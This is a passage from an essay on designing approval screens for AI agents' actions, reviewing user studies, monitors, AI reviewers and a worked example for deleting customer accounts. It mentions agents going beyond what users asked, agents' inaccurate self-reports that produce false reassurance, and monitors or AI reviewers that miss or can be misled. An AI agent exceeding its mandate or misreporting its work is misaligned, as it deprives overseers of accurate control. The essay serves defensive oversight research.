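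Their permission decisions also depended on whether they could undo the action. Similarly, the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) wanted to be asked for approval mainly when the agent was about to send an email, which they couldn't take back. Unlike a forecast storm, some AI actions can be undone. If a company can restore deleted accounts in a minute, the approver has little reason to care whether the total is 1,400 or 1,600, so misreading the edge of the range does little harm.

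I suspect that practice and easy checks would correct many misreadings of routine requests but would help much less with rare disasters, unfamiliar systems and hurried decisions, where misreadings do the most harm.

### Eighty people and four approval screens

The best evidence that the approval screen matters comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor records which files an agent used to make other files. They built an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger on top of this monitor and compared the screen with three others.

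Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part, with 20 assigned to each screen. Each decided on 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start.

The plainest screen gave a short description of the action. The next one added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. Another added the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log of the agent's actions. The Ledger contained the same facts as the log, but arranged them around the consequence of approving. It quoted the restriction at the top, set the file's history beside the pending action, and connected the two in a statement just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement was that "the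 attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. The approver had to judge whether this broke the restriction, and could open the log entries behind the statement.

The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that approvers allow, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals they allow. A screen that made people refuse everything would reduce both rates to zero, so evaluators need both to judge a screen.

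| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts arranged as a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the plainest screen to the Ledger. Giving people more facts accounted for 22.5 points and arranging the facts for the other 8.3, but the effect of arrangement is much less certain. After adjusting for the kind of task, the length of the workflow and differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.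 If the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that the arrangement reduces unsafe approvals. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

People also decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, and their stated confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. They rated the two about equally for workload (43 and 44 out of 100), well above the 27 for the plainest screen.

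Participants also refused more harmless requests with the Ledger, approving 103 of 120 compared with 110 with the plainest screen. Those extra refusals matter more when fewer than half of all requests are harmful, as in most workplaces. If 1% are harmful, 1,000 requests include 10 harmful and 990 harmless ones. At the study's rates, approvers who switched from the plainest screen to the Ledger would refuse about three more of the harmful requests and about 58 more of the harmless ones. If each refusal gives up $5,000, as in the clean-up example, the switch is worth making when each harm costs $500,000 but not when it costs $50,000.

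The Ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain through several intermediate files. Participants approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with either the log or the Ledger. Thirty decisions per screen are weak evidence, but a deletion that spreads from a reseller's account through several tables has the same structure. Hossain and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead of a single statement.

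### "Unknown" verdicts and confident summaries

The monitor behind the screen returns "unknown" whenever its record has a gap, even if nothing in the record looks wrong, so an incomplete record can't make an action look safe. But if a diagram leaves both safe and unexamined systems unshaded, approvers can easily mistake an unexamined system for a safe one.

In a test without human participants, the monitor examined 120 forbidden actions. It flagged 107, missed 7 and marked 6 "unknown". The monitor was also tested as a gate that blocked actions it flagged or marked "unknown". Two small open models under attack each did 120 runs with the gate and 120 without it. The gate reduced the runs that ended in a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate.

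Blocking every action with an "unknown" verdict also blocks harmless work when records are incomplete. With part of the log missing, one agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That seems sensible, but the participants never saw the verdicts, so we don't know how people respond when a screen shows "unknown". Some might treat it as a warning and others as a formality.

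The researchers also warn that approvers who use the Ledger have to trust the monitor's account, so a wrong summary that sounds confident could cause the overreliance that the screen is supposed to prevent. In real use, each of the seven missed violations might reach the approver with a clear, well-organised statement that left out the forbidden part. All the summaries in the user study were correct, so Hossain and colleagues propose testing next whether approvers can catch a wrong one.

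The study supports the premise that approvers' decisions depend on what they are shown. It provides no evidence on whether approvers misread uncertainty, because the Ledger presented facts about where a file came from and included no probabilities, ranges or drawn edges.

### Faster checks and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent gives its user. Their version listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Users could select an item to see the evidence for it.

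Twelve employees of a large technology company used both versions to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Their judgments were correct about 77% of the time with the new design and 73% with the old one, a difference of two decisions out of 48. When they rejected a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new design instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one.

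With so few people, that last difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The ticks may explain it, because they followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. In the Ledger study, where a separate monitor supplied true statements, people's confidence became more accurate. I suspect the source of the information matters more here than the layout, but no study has varied the two separately.

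In an earlier part of the same research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people three kinds of summary. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. An approver could easily make the same mistake with a forecast that explains step by step why a deletion will stay within 1,500 accounts.

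Warnings can also reassure people. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen repeated reminders or alerts. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". An approver might take a careful-looking uncertainty range as a sign that the agent is careful, and pay less attention to the range itself. If so, a display that readers understand perfectly could still lead to more bad approvals.

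### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown approvers the same predicted side effects with the uncertainty displayed in different ways, though one may exist outside the preprints where most research on agents appears. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a similar design. Its participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day, but the researchers varied which actions needed permission and kept the descriptions the same. There is at least some demand for such displays, since a user of the agent in *Morae* (2025), which pauses to let people make choices, asked for a confidence score to help decide when to step in.

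The closest experiment, in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), tested whether people notice when an AI has misunderstood them. It used recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The 210 participants read an exchange and then accepted the AI's move, undid it, asked for an explanation or gave a clearer instruction. The AI was right on about 36% of the moves.

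| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's usual message | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the AI's own estimate was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The usual message and a view of the AI's board | 30% | 65% |

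With the usual message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Just describing the chosen piece helped a lot, as exact details did in the Ledger study. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers used the answer key to put them only on wrong moves.

A real agent doesn't know for certain which of its moves are wrong. When the AI used its own estimates to decide where to express doubt, 69% of its doubtful messages were about wrong moves, compared with about 64% if it had chosen moves at random. People accepted fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but also fewer correct ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the AI expressed doubt about a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

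So people respond to an AI's stated uncertainty, but it helps them only if the AI is more uncertain when it is wrong. Coding agents' estimates of their own success barely differed between working and failed patches, so showing such estimates on an approval screen could make decisions worse, even if the screen displayed them perfectly.

But Poelitz and colleagues didn't compare different ways of expressing the same doubt. The doubt was in words and concerned which piece the person meant, not what else the move would change. Participants saw no edge that they could mistake for a limit, or shaded area that they could mistake for damage. It is still unknown whether approvers show the containment effect or make the deterministic construal error.

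### When people stop reading

All of this assumes that approvers read the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show inattention, because a perfect approver would also allow 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Better evidence of inattention is that users who see a plan for a whole piece of work reject it 39% of the time, although people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

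Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check. But the automatic check caught 89%, about six times the testers' 13.6%, and these two problems probably don't explain a difference that large.

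Participants in the Ledger study did much better than the testers, refusing 45% of harmful requests even with the plainest screen. Their only job was to review 12 requests, half of them harmful, while the testers saw a single dangerous command in the middle of other work. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, the fading of attention through repetition, to become the main risk when violations are rare, so the unsafe approval rates they report are probably lower than they would be in everyday use.

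Reading carefully also takes more time than people are likely to spend. At the Ledger's median of 33 seconds each, a hundred requests a day would take 55 minutes. Many users avoid the requests instead, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. An agent may have more autonomy than its owner realises if it runs without these checks or if somebody approves its requests without reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about financial firms, where an agent's official level of autonomy may depend on a person's approval.

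Poor prompts are part of the cause. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports studied. In 80 of them, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. People have little reason to keep reading uninformative prompts, so showing the predicted effects might hold their attention for longer. Nobody seems to have tested that over weeks of use.

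Designers can also ask approvers for fewer decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several ways, including one decision for a batch of actions, permission for a whole session, and questions only when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. But a batch makes the approver judge the combined risk of its actions, and permission for a session covers actions that nobody has yet predicted. A confidence threshold depends on the agent being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

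The design of the screen and the research on forecasts hardly matter for someone who approves by reflex. The design may matter more for someone who glances at the screen, because a glance is enough to take in a shape, a colour or a large number, but not a caption explaining that changes may occur outside the shading.

### Review by a second AI

If approvers stop reading, a second AI can review the actions instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely. Before it can act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's request, the security rules and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the action. If it refuses, it gives a reason so that the first agent can look for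 a safer way.

This reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher rate than Claude Code's human users, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 97%. It refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. People and programs found ways to mislead it in testing, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

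In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943, at least when the person was reading prompts during other work. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those that used its AI reviewer, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

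An AI reviewer can misjudge a forecast too, although it doesn't get tired after 50 prompts. The AI approver that Wu and colleagues tested refused far more harmless tasks when it saw predicted side effects than when it saw observed ones. So how a system presents uncertain effects matters even when the approver is an AI.

An AI model that is good at explaining past failures may still be a poor choice of reviewer. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had AI models supervise recorded runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A supervisor could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst of the five supervisors, although it was among the best at finding the decisive mistake once a run had failed.

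An AI reviewer that refuses nine in ten dangerous actions still allows one, so it is also not an enforced limit. Anthropic still recommends that people, rather than an AI, review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include deleting customer accounts from a production database.

Human approvers may benefit mainly from seeing far fewer requests. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 720 of every 10,000 actions would have interrupted a user under manual approval, but only three did with the AI reviewer. Somebody who gets three requests instead of 720 has time to read them. The remaining requests are for actions that the reviewer refused and that the agent couldn't find a safer way to do, so a larger share of them should be dangerous, and their side effects may be hard to predict. I expect the findings about forecasts to apply best to these approvers, because they are in much the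 same position as a resident deciding what to do about one approaching storm.

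## An approval screen built from the evidence, and how to test it

An approver who gets only a few difficult requests a day has time to read a detailed screen. The screen below is for the account deletion. Its design is inferred from research on forecasts and approvals, and nobody has tested it.

Suppose the agent has done a dry run in the company's European database but doesn't have permission to do one in the others. The dry run shows exactly what would be deleted there, and the agent has to forecast the other deletions from the company's last 99 clean-ups. These details are invented, like the rest of the example.

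> **Delete stale customer accounts?**
>
> **Request:** You asked the agent to "remove stale accounts". It took "stale" to mean no log-in for three years.
>
> **Known changes:** The agent will delete these 412 accounts from the European database (open list).
>
> **Forecast:** Across all databases, it will probably delete 1,000 to 1,500 accounts, but there is a 7% chance that it will delete more than 1,500 (this includes the outcome below).
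>
> **Worst credible outcome:** In about 2 of every 100 requests like this one, the deletion spreads from a reseller's account and removes 40,000 records of live customers. The company's approval threshold for a loss this large is 1 in 100.
>
> **Can it be undone?** Partly. An engineer can restore last night's backup, but that erases every change made since. Customers will have lost access for hours.
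>
> **Enforced limits:** The agent's login works only in the customer databases. Nothing limits how many records it can delete there.
>
> **Not checked:** The agent could not find out whether the mailing program will write to customers whose accounts disappear.
>
> **Source:** A dry run in Europe at 9:40 today, and the last 99 clean-ups. Of those 99 totals, 87 fell inside the forecast range, 5 below it and 7 above it. Two of the 7 had spread to live customers.
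>
> Approve / Refuse / Add a limit of 2,000 records / Ask an engineer for a full dry run ($200)

### Why each line is there

Showing the known changes helps prevent people from approving the right command with the wrong target. In April 2022, a script at the software company Atlassian deleted 883 entire customer sites in 23 minutes, when engineers had meant to remove a single app. Atlassian found that colleagues had reviewed how the script called the deletion service, but not what the IDs in the script referred to. The service accepted IDs for both apps and whole sites, and didn't warn which it would delete.

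The script was not an AI agent, but approval prompts for agents often have the same gap. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. A prompt that read "Delete 883 customer sites" would be much harder to approve by mistake.

The evidence for this line is fairly good, since showing exact details reduced unsafe approvals in a small study by Hossain and colleagues. They also recommend quoting the user's own words and asking for approval again if the details change. The screen adds how the agent interpreted "stale" because otherwise the approver can't see that the agent had to guess.

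The forecast puts the range and the chance of exceeding it in one sentence because people often ignore a separate key. The support for this is moderate, but it comes from studies of weather forecasts. Joslyn and Savelli found far fewer gross misreadings with text than with a bracket, and stating both possible outcomes improved people's understanding of rain forecasts. The note in parentheses is meant to stop approvers from adding the 7% and the 2%.

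The worst outcome needs its own line because a 90% range leaves it out and a random sample of 20 outcomes will probably miss it. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average can hide the 1% of cases in which an agent causes a catastrophe. The arithmetic behind this line is solid, but no experiment has shown that seeing it improves approvers' decisions. Stating the risk as a number of requests instead of "2%" should make the reference class clearer.

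Practitioners want to know whether they can undo an action, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing both the answer and the means of recovery. A simple yes would often mislead. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever ordered the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring the company's backup fails at least the last two, because it needs an engineer and customers will have noticed the change.

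Restoring a backup can also do damage. In all eight cases Waghmare and Sufi tested, a program edited a file, a second person's edit followed, and restoring the original erased that second edit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since cancelling a command does not remove data that somebody has already copied. The screen therefore mentions the lost changes and the hours without access. The three conditions are well reasoned, but nobody has measured whether such a line changes approvals.

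The line on enforced limits also includes the limit that is missing, because an approver could otherwise easily assume that the database stops at 1,500. No study has tested this label, so the recommendation rests on evidence that people mistake the edges of a range for limits. A designer should list a limit as enforced only after checking that the software enforces it.

The label "Not checked" keeps approvers from mistaking an unexamined system for a safe one. Hossain and colleagues advise showing gaps in the evidence as gaps, but they didn't test how people respond to them, so their advice is weak support for the label. The line should say which program and which question weren't checked. A standing notice that other effects may occur would apply to every request, and approvers would soon skip it.

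The evidence on showing the source and past accuracy is mixed. People deciding whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers became more cautious when the stated confidence was low, but a forecast's past performance made no significant difference to expert nurse schedulers. The screen counts the disasters separately because a good record for the range gives no assurance about them.

### The same request with a ring

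A worse screen might look like this:

> **Delete stale customer accounts? Medium risk (5/10)**
>
> About 1,200 accounts (1,000–1,500)
>
> *[A diagram of the company's systems, with a red ring around six of them and the label "affected systems". The mailing program is outside the ring.]*
>
> Approve / Refuse

An approver would probably conclude that the mailing program is safe, but the agent couldn't check it. The approver might also think that all six systems inside the ring will change, but the agent included every system with at least a 10% chance of changing.

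The most serious mistake concerns the customer databases. They are inside the ring whether the agent deletes 1,200 stale accounts or 40,000 records of live customers, so the picture is the same in both cases. With "1,000–1,500" printed above a closed line, the approver has good reason to read 1,500 as the maximum.

Some commercial tools have parts of this design. Harness's *IaCM Blast Radius Agent* reviews a planned change to servers and databases, gives it a single risk score from 1 to 10, and draws a graph of the systems that depend on one another. Users can set the graph to show one, two or three steps from a chosen system, so harm could still occur four steps away, outside the graph. The tool is much better than the ring because it also lists every planned change and summarises the main risks in words. But the score combines likelihood and severity, so a likely nuisance and an unlikely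 disaster can both score 5.

### Four objections

The worked screen is about 250 words long and takes roughly a minute to read, nearly twice the median decision time with Hossain and colleagues' Ledger. Few people will regularly spend that long on an approval. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully and 34% said they skim them. The survey also found that 42% sometimes skip an agent's explanation of its reasoning because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

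A company should therefore reserve the full screen for requests that exceed a threshold, are hard to undo or have an important unchecked effect. At a minute each, three screens a day take three minutes, while a hundred would take more than an hour and a half. For people who skim, the designer could put the worst outcome at the top in larger type. Showing only the command would not solve the problem, because people already approve these short prompts without understanding them.

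A list of possible harms could well also make approvers refuse harmless requests, as it did with Wu and colleagues' AI approver. Stating the company's threshold should help, because it can justify approval as well as refusal. If the chance of the deletion spreading were 0.3% instead of 2%, approval would be worth $3,485 on average, and the screen would show a risk well below the threshold. The extra buttons should also help, since an approver with doubts can ask for a dry run instead of refusing.

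Vivid but remote risks can cause alarm too. Students overestimated tornado probabilities even when the forecast gave them as percentages. The designer needs a rule for which outcomes are credible enough to list. One option is to list any outcome whose expected cost is more than a tenth of the action's value, which is $500 for the clean-up. A $500,000 loss would then be listed at any probability above 0.1%. A one-in-a-million chance of the same loss has an expected cost of 50 cents, so it would be left off.

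The tenth is an arbitrary choice, and the rule can leave out many small outcomes whose combined cost is large. Ten omitted outcomes with an expected cost of $400 each add up to $4,000, most of what the clean-up is worth. The agent should add up the expected costs of the outcomes it leaves out and list the largest ones until the rest total less than $500.

The objection about false precision is the hardest to answer. The 2% comes from two disasters in 99 clean-ups. A 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which includes the company's 1% threshold. Writing "about 2 of every 100" and showing the count of disasters at least lets the approver see how little evidence there is.

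The estimate still helps the approver decide. At a risk of 0.2%, approving would gain $3,990 on average, but at 7% it would lose $30,350. An approver who can't tell where in that interval the risk lies has good reason to refuse or to pay $200 for a dry run.

If the agent has no comparable record, it should report that instead of making up a percentage, because agents often assess their own work inaccurately.

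### When to change the action instead

A company that has lost the records of live customers twice in 99 clean-ups needs a cap on deletions more than a better-worded screen. If the database enforced a cap of 2,000 records, including linked records, it would cancel any deletion that exceeded it. The company would then gain about $4,900 on average by approving the clean-up, instead of losing $5,100.

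A good backup reduces the loss from a disaster, not its probability. If fast restoration cuts the loss from $500,000 to $50,000, the approval threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, and a 2% risk becomes acceptable. The company has to test the restoration first, including what happens to changes customers make between the backup and the restoration.

After its own accident, Atlassian (2022) planned to use "soft deletes", which hide data for a time before destroying it, in all its systems. It also planned staged deletion and tested procedures for reversing deletions. In a later update, Atlassian reported that it had reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing to add a delay before deleting a site.

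A trial on 50 randomly chosen accounts can falsely reassure the approver. If one of the 1,200 accounts belongs to a reseller, the trial will miss it about 96% of the time and go smoothly. The trial should instead use the 50 accounts with the most linked records, and run on a copy of the database.

These remedies are better than a new display whenever the harm they prevent outweighs the burden they add, or when the decision depends on something the approver can't judge, such as how two databases interact. Asking people more often is a poor substitute for an enforced limit, which works whatever the approver answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people could write rules in advance to allow an assistant's actions, forbid them or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Under those rules, 148 actions that went beyond the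 user's request still ran, and people had personally approved 133 of them.

### Testing what people think it means

The example screen may fail for reasons that no weather study could reveal, so a company should test it before relying on it. The company should first check what people think the screen means.

Joslyn and Savelli warn that most studies can't detect the deterministic construal error, because researchers mention uncertainty before asking about it. They advise starting with an open question. Each participant would see one screen and answer "What does this screen tell you?" before anyone mentions forecasts, ranges or chance.

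Testers can then ask more specific questions. Asking "What is the most the agent could delete?" would show who mistakes 1,500 for a maximum. Asking "How many accounts will it most likely delete?" would show who mistakes one end of the range for the forecast.

Each format needs different people. Somebody who has learned from one screen that the total is uncertain will carry that knowledge over to the next. Four formats would separate the main explanations:

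| Format | What it helps to show |
| --- | --- |
| One number, "about 1,200 accounts", with no uncertainty | What people assume when nobody mentions uncertainty |
| The ring and the risk score | How badly the ring misleads on its own |
| The worked screen, as text only | Whether the sentences improve understanding |
| The worked screen with the ring added | Whether the ring misleads even beside the sentences |

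The version without uncertainty matters because people already expect forecasts to be inexact. In Savelli and Joslyn's temperature study, people who saw only a single number expected a wider spread of temperatures than people who saw a range. Without that comparison, researchers could conclude that a display taught people something they already assumed.

Researchers shouldn't choose between screens by asking people which one they like or find clear. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study of climate graphics in which people's sense of how well they understood a graphic was largely unrelated to how well they actually understood it.

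### Testing what people approve

A separate group should then make approval decisions, because people who had already answered the questions about meaning would be on their guard. The new group could supervise an agent through a simulated working day, as in the permission-rules study. But seven of that study's 18 actions went beyond the request, far more than an approver would normally see. A more realistic session would have one harmful approval request among about 60 harmless ones, with other work to do in between.

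Two versions of the request can test how approvers read the end of the range. In one, the company pays a $200,000 penalty if it deletes more than 1,490 accounts. In the other, the threshold is 1,510 accounts. Both versions cap deletions at 2,000, which removes the larger disaster from the decision. The chance of a penalty is about 5% either way, so the expected penalty is about $10,000 for an action worth $5,000, and the approver should refuse both. If people refuse at 1,490 but approve at 1,510, they are treating the end of the range as a limit.

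In a matching harmless request, the penalty would start at 2,500 accounts. The cap makes that total impossible, so a person who understands the enforced limit should approve the request. Requests like this would show whether a screen helps people distinguish a limit from a forecast or only makes them refuse more often.

"Harmful" here must mean that the company should refuse the request given the stated costs and probabilities, whether or not anything goes wrong in the simulation. Otherwise the test would penalise good decisions that happened to turn out badly. Every format must also state the penalty, so that every group has a reason to care.

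The test needs many people because harm is kept rare, so each person makes only one decision about a harmful request. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 86% to 76%, researchers would need about 240 people for each format, or 960 in all. If half of each group saw the penalty at 1,490 and half at 1,510, the test could reliably detect a gap between the halves only if it was about 15 percentage points or more. Finding out whether that gap differs between formats would take more people. Another group should see the original request, because the edge test doesn't show whether approvers notice the 2% chance of disaster.

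The researchers should report the unsafe and legitimate approval rates together, and decide beforehand how many extra refusals of legitimate requests they would accept. Hossain and colleagues couldn't show that the Ledger kept legitimate approvals within five percentage points of the plain log's. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a fall of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5.

If the example screen reduced unsafe approvals only by making people refuse everything, or did no better than a screen showing "about 1,200 accounts", the company should drop it and spend the money on the cap.
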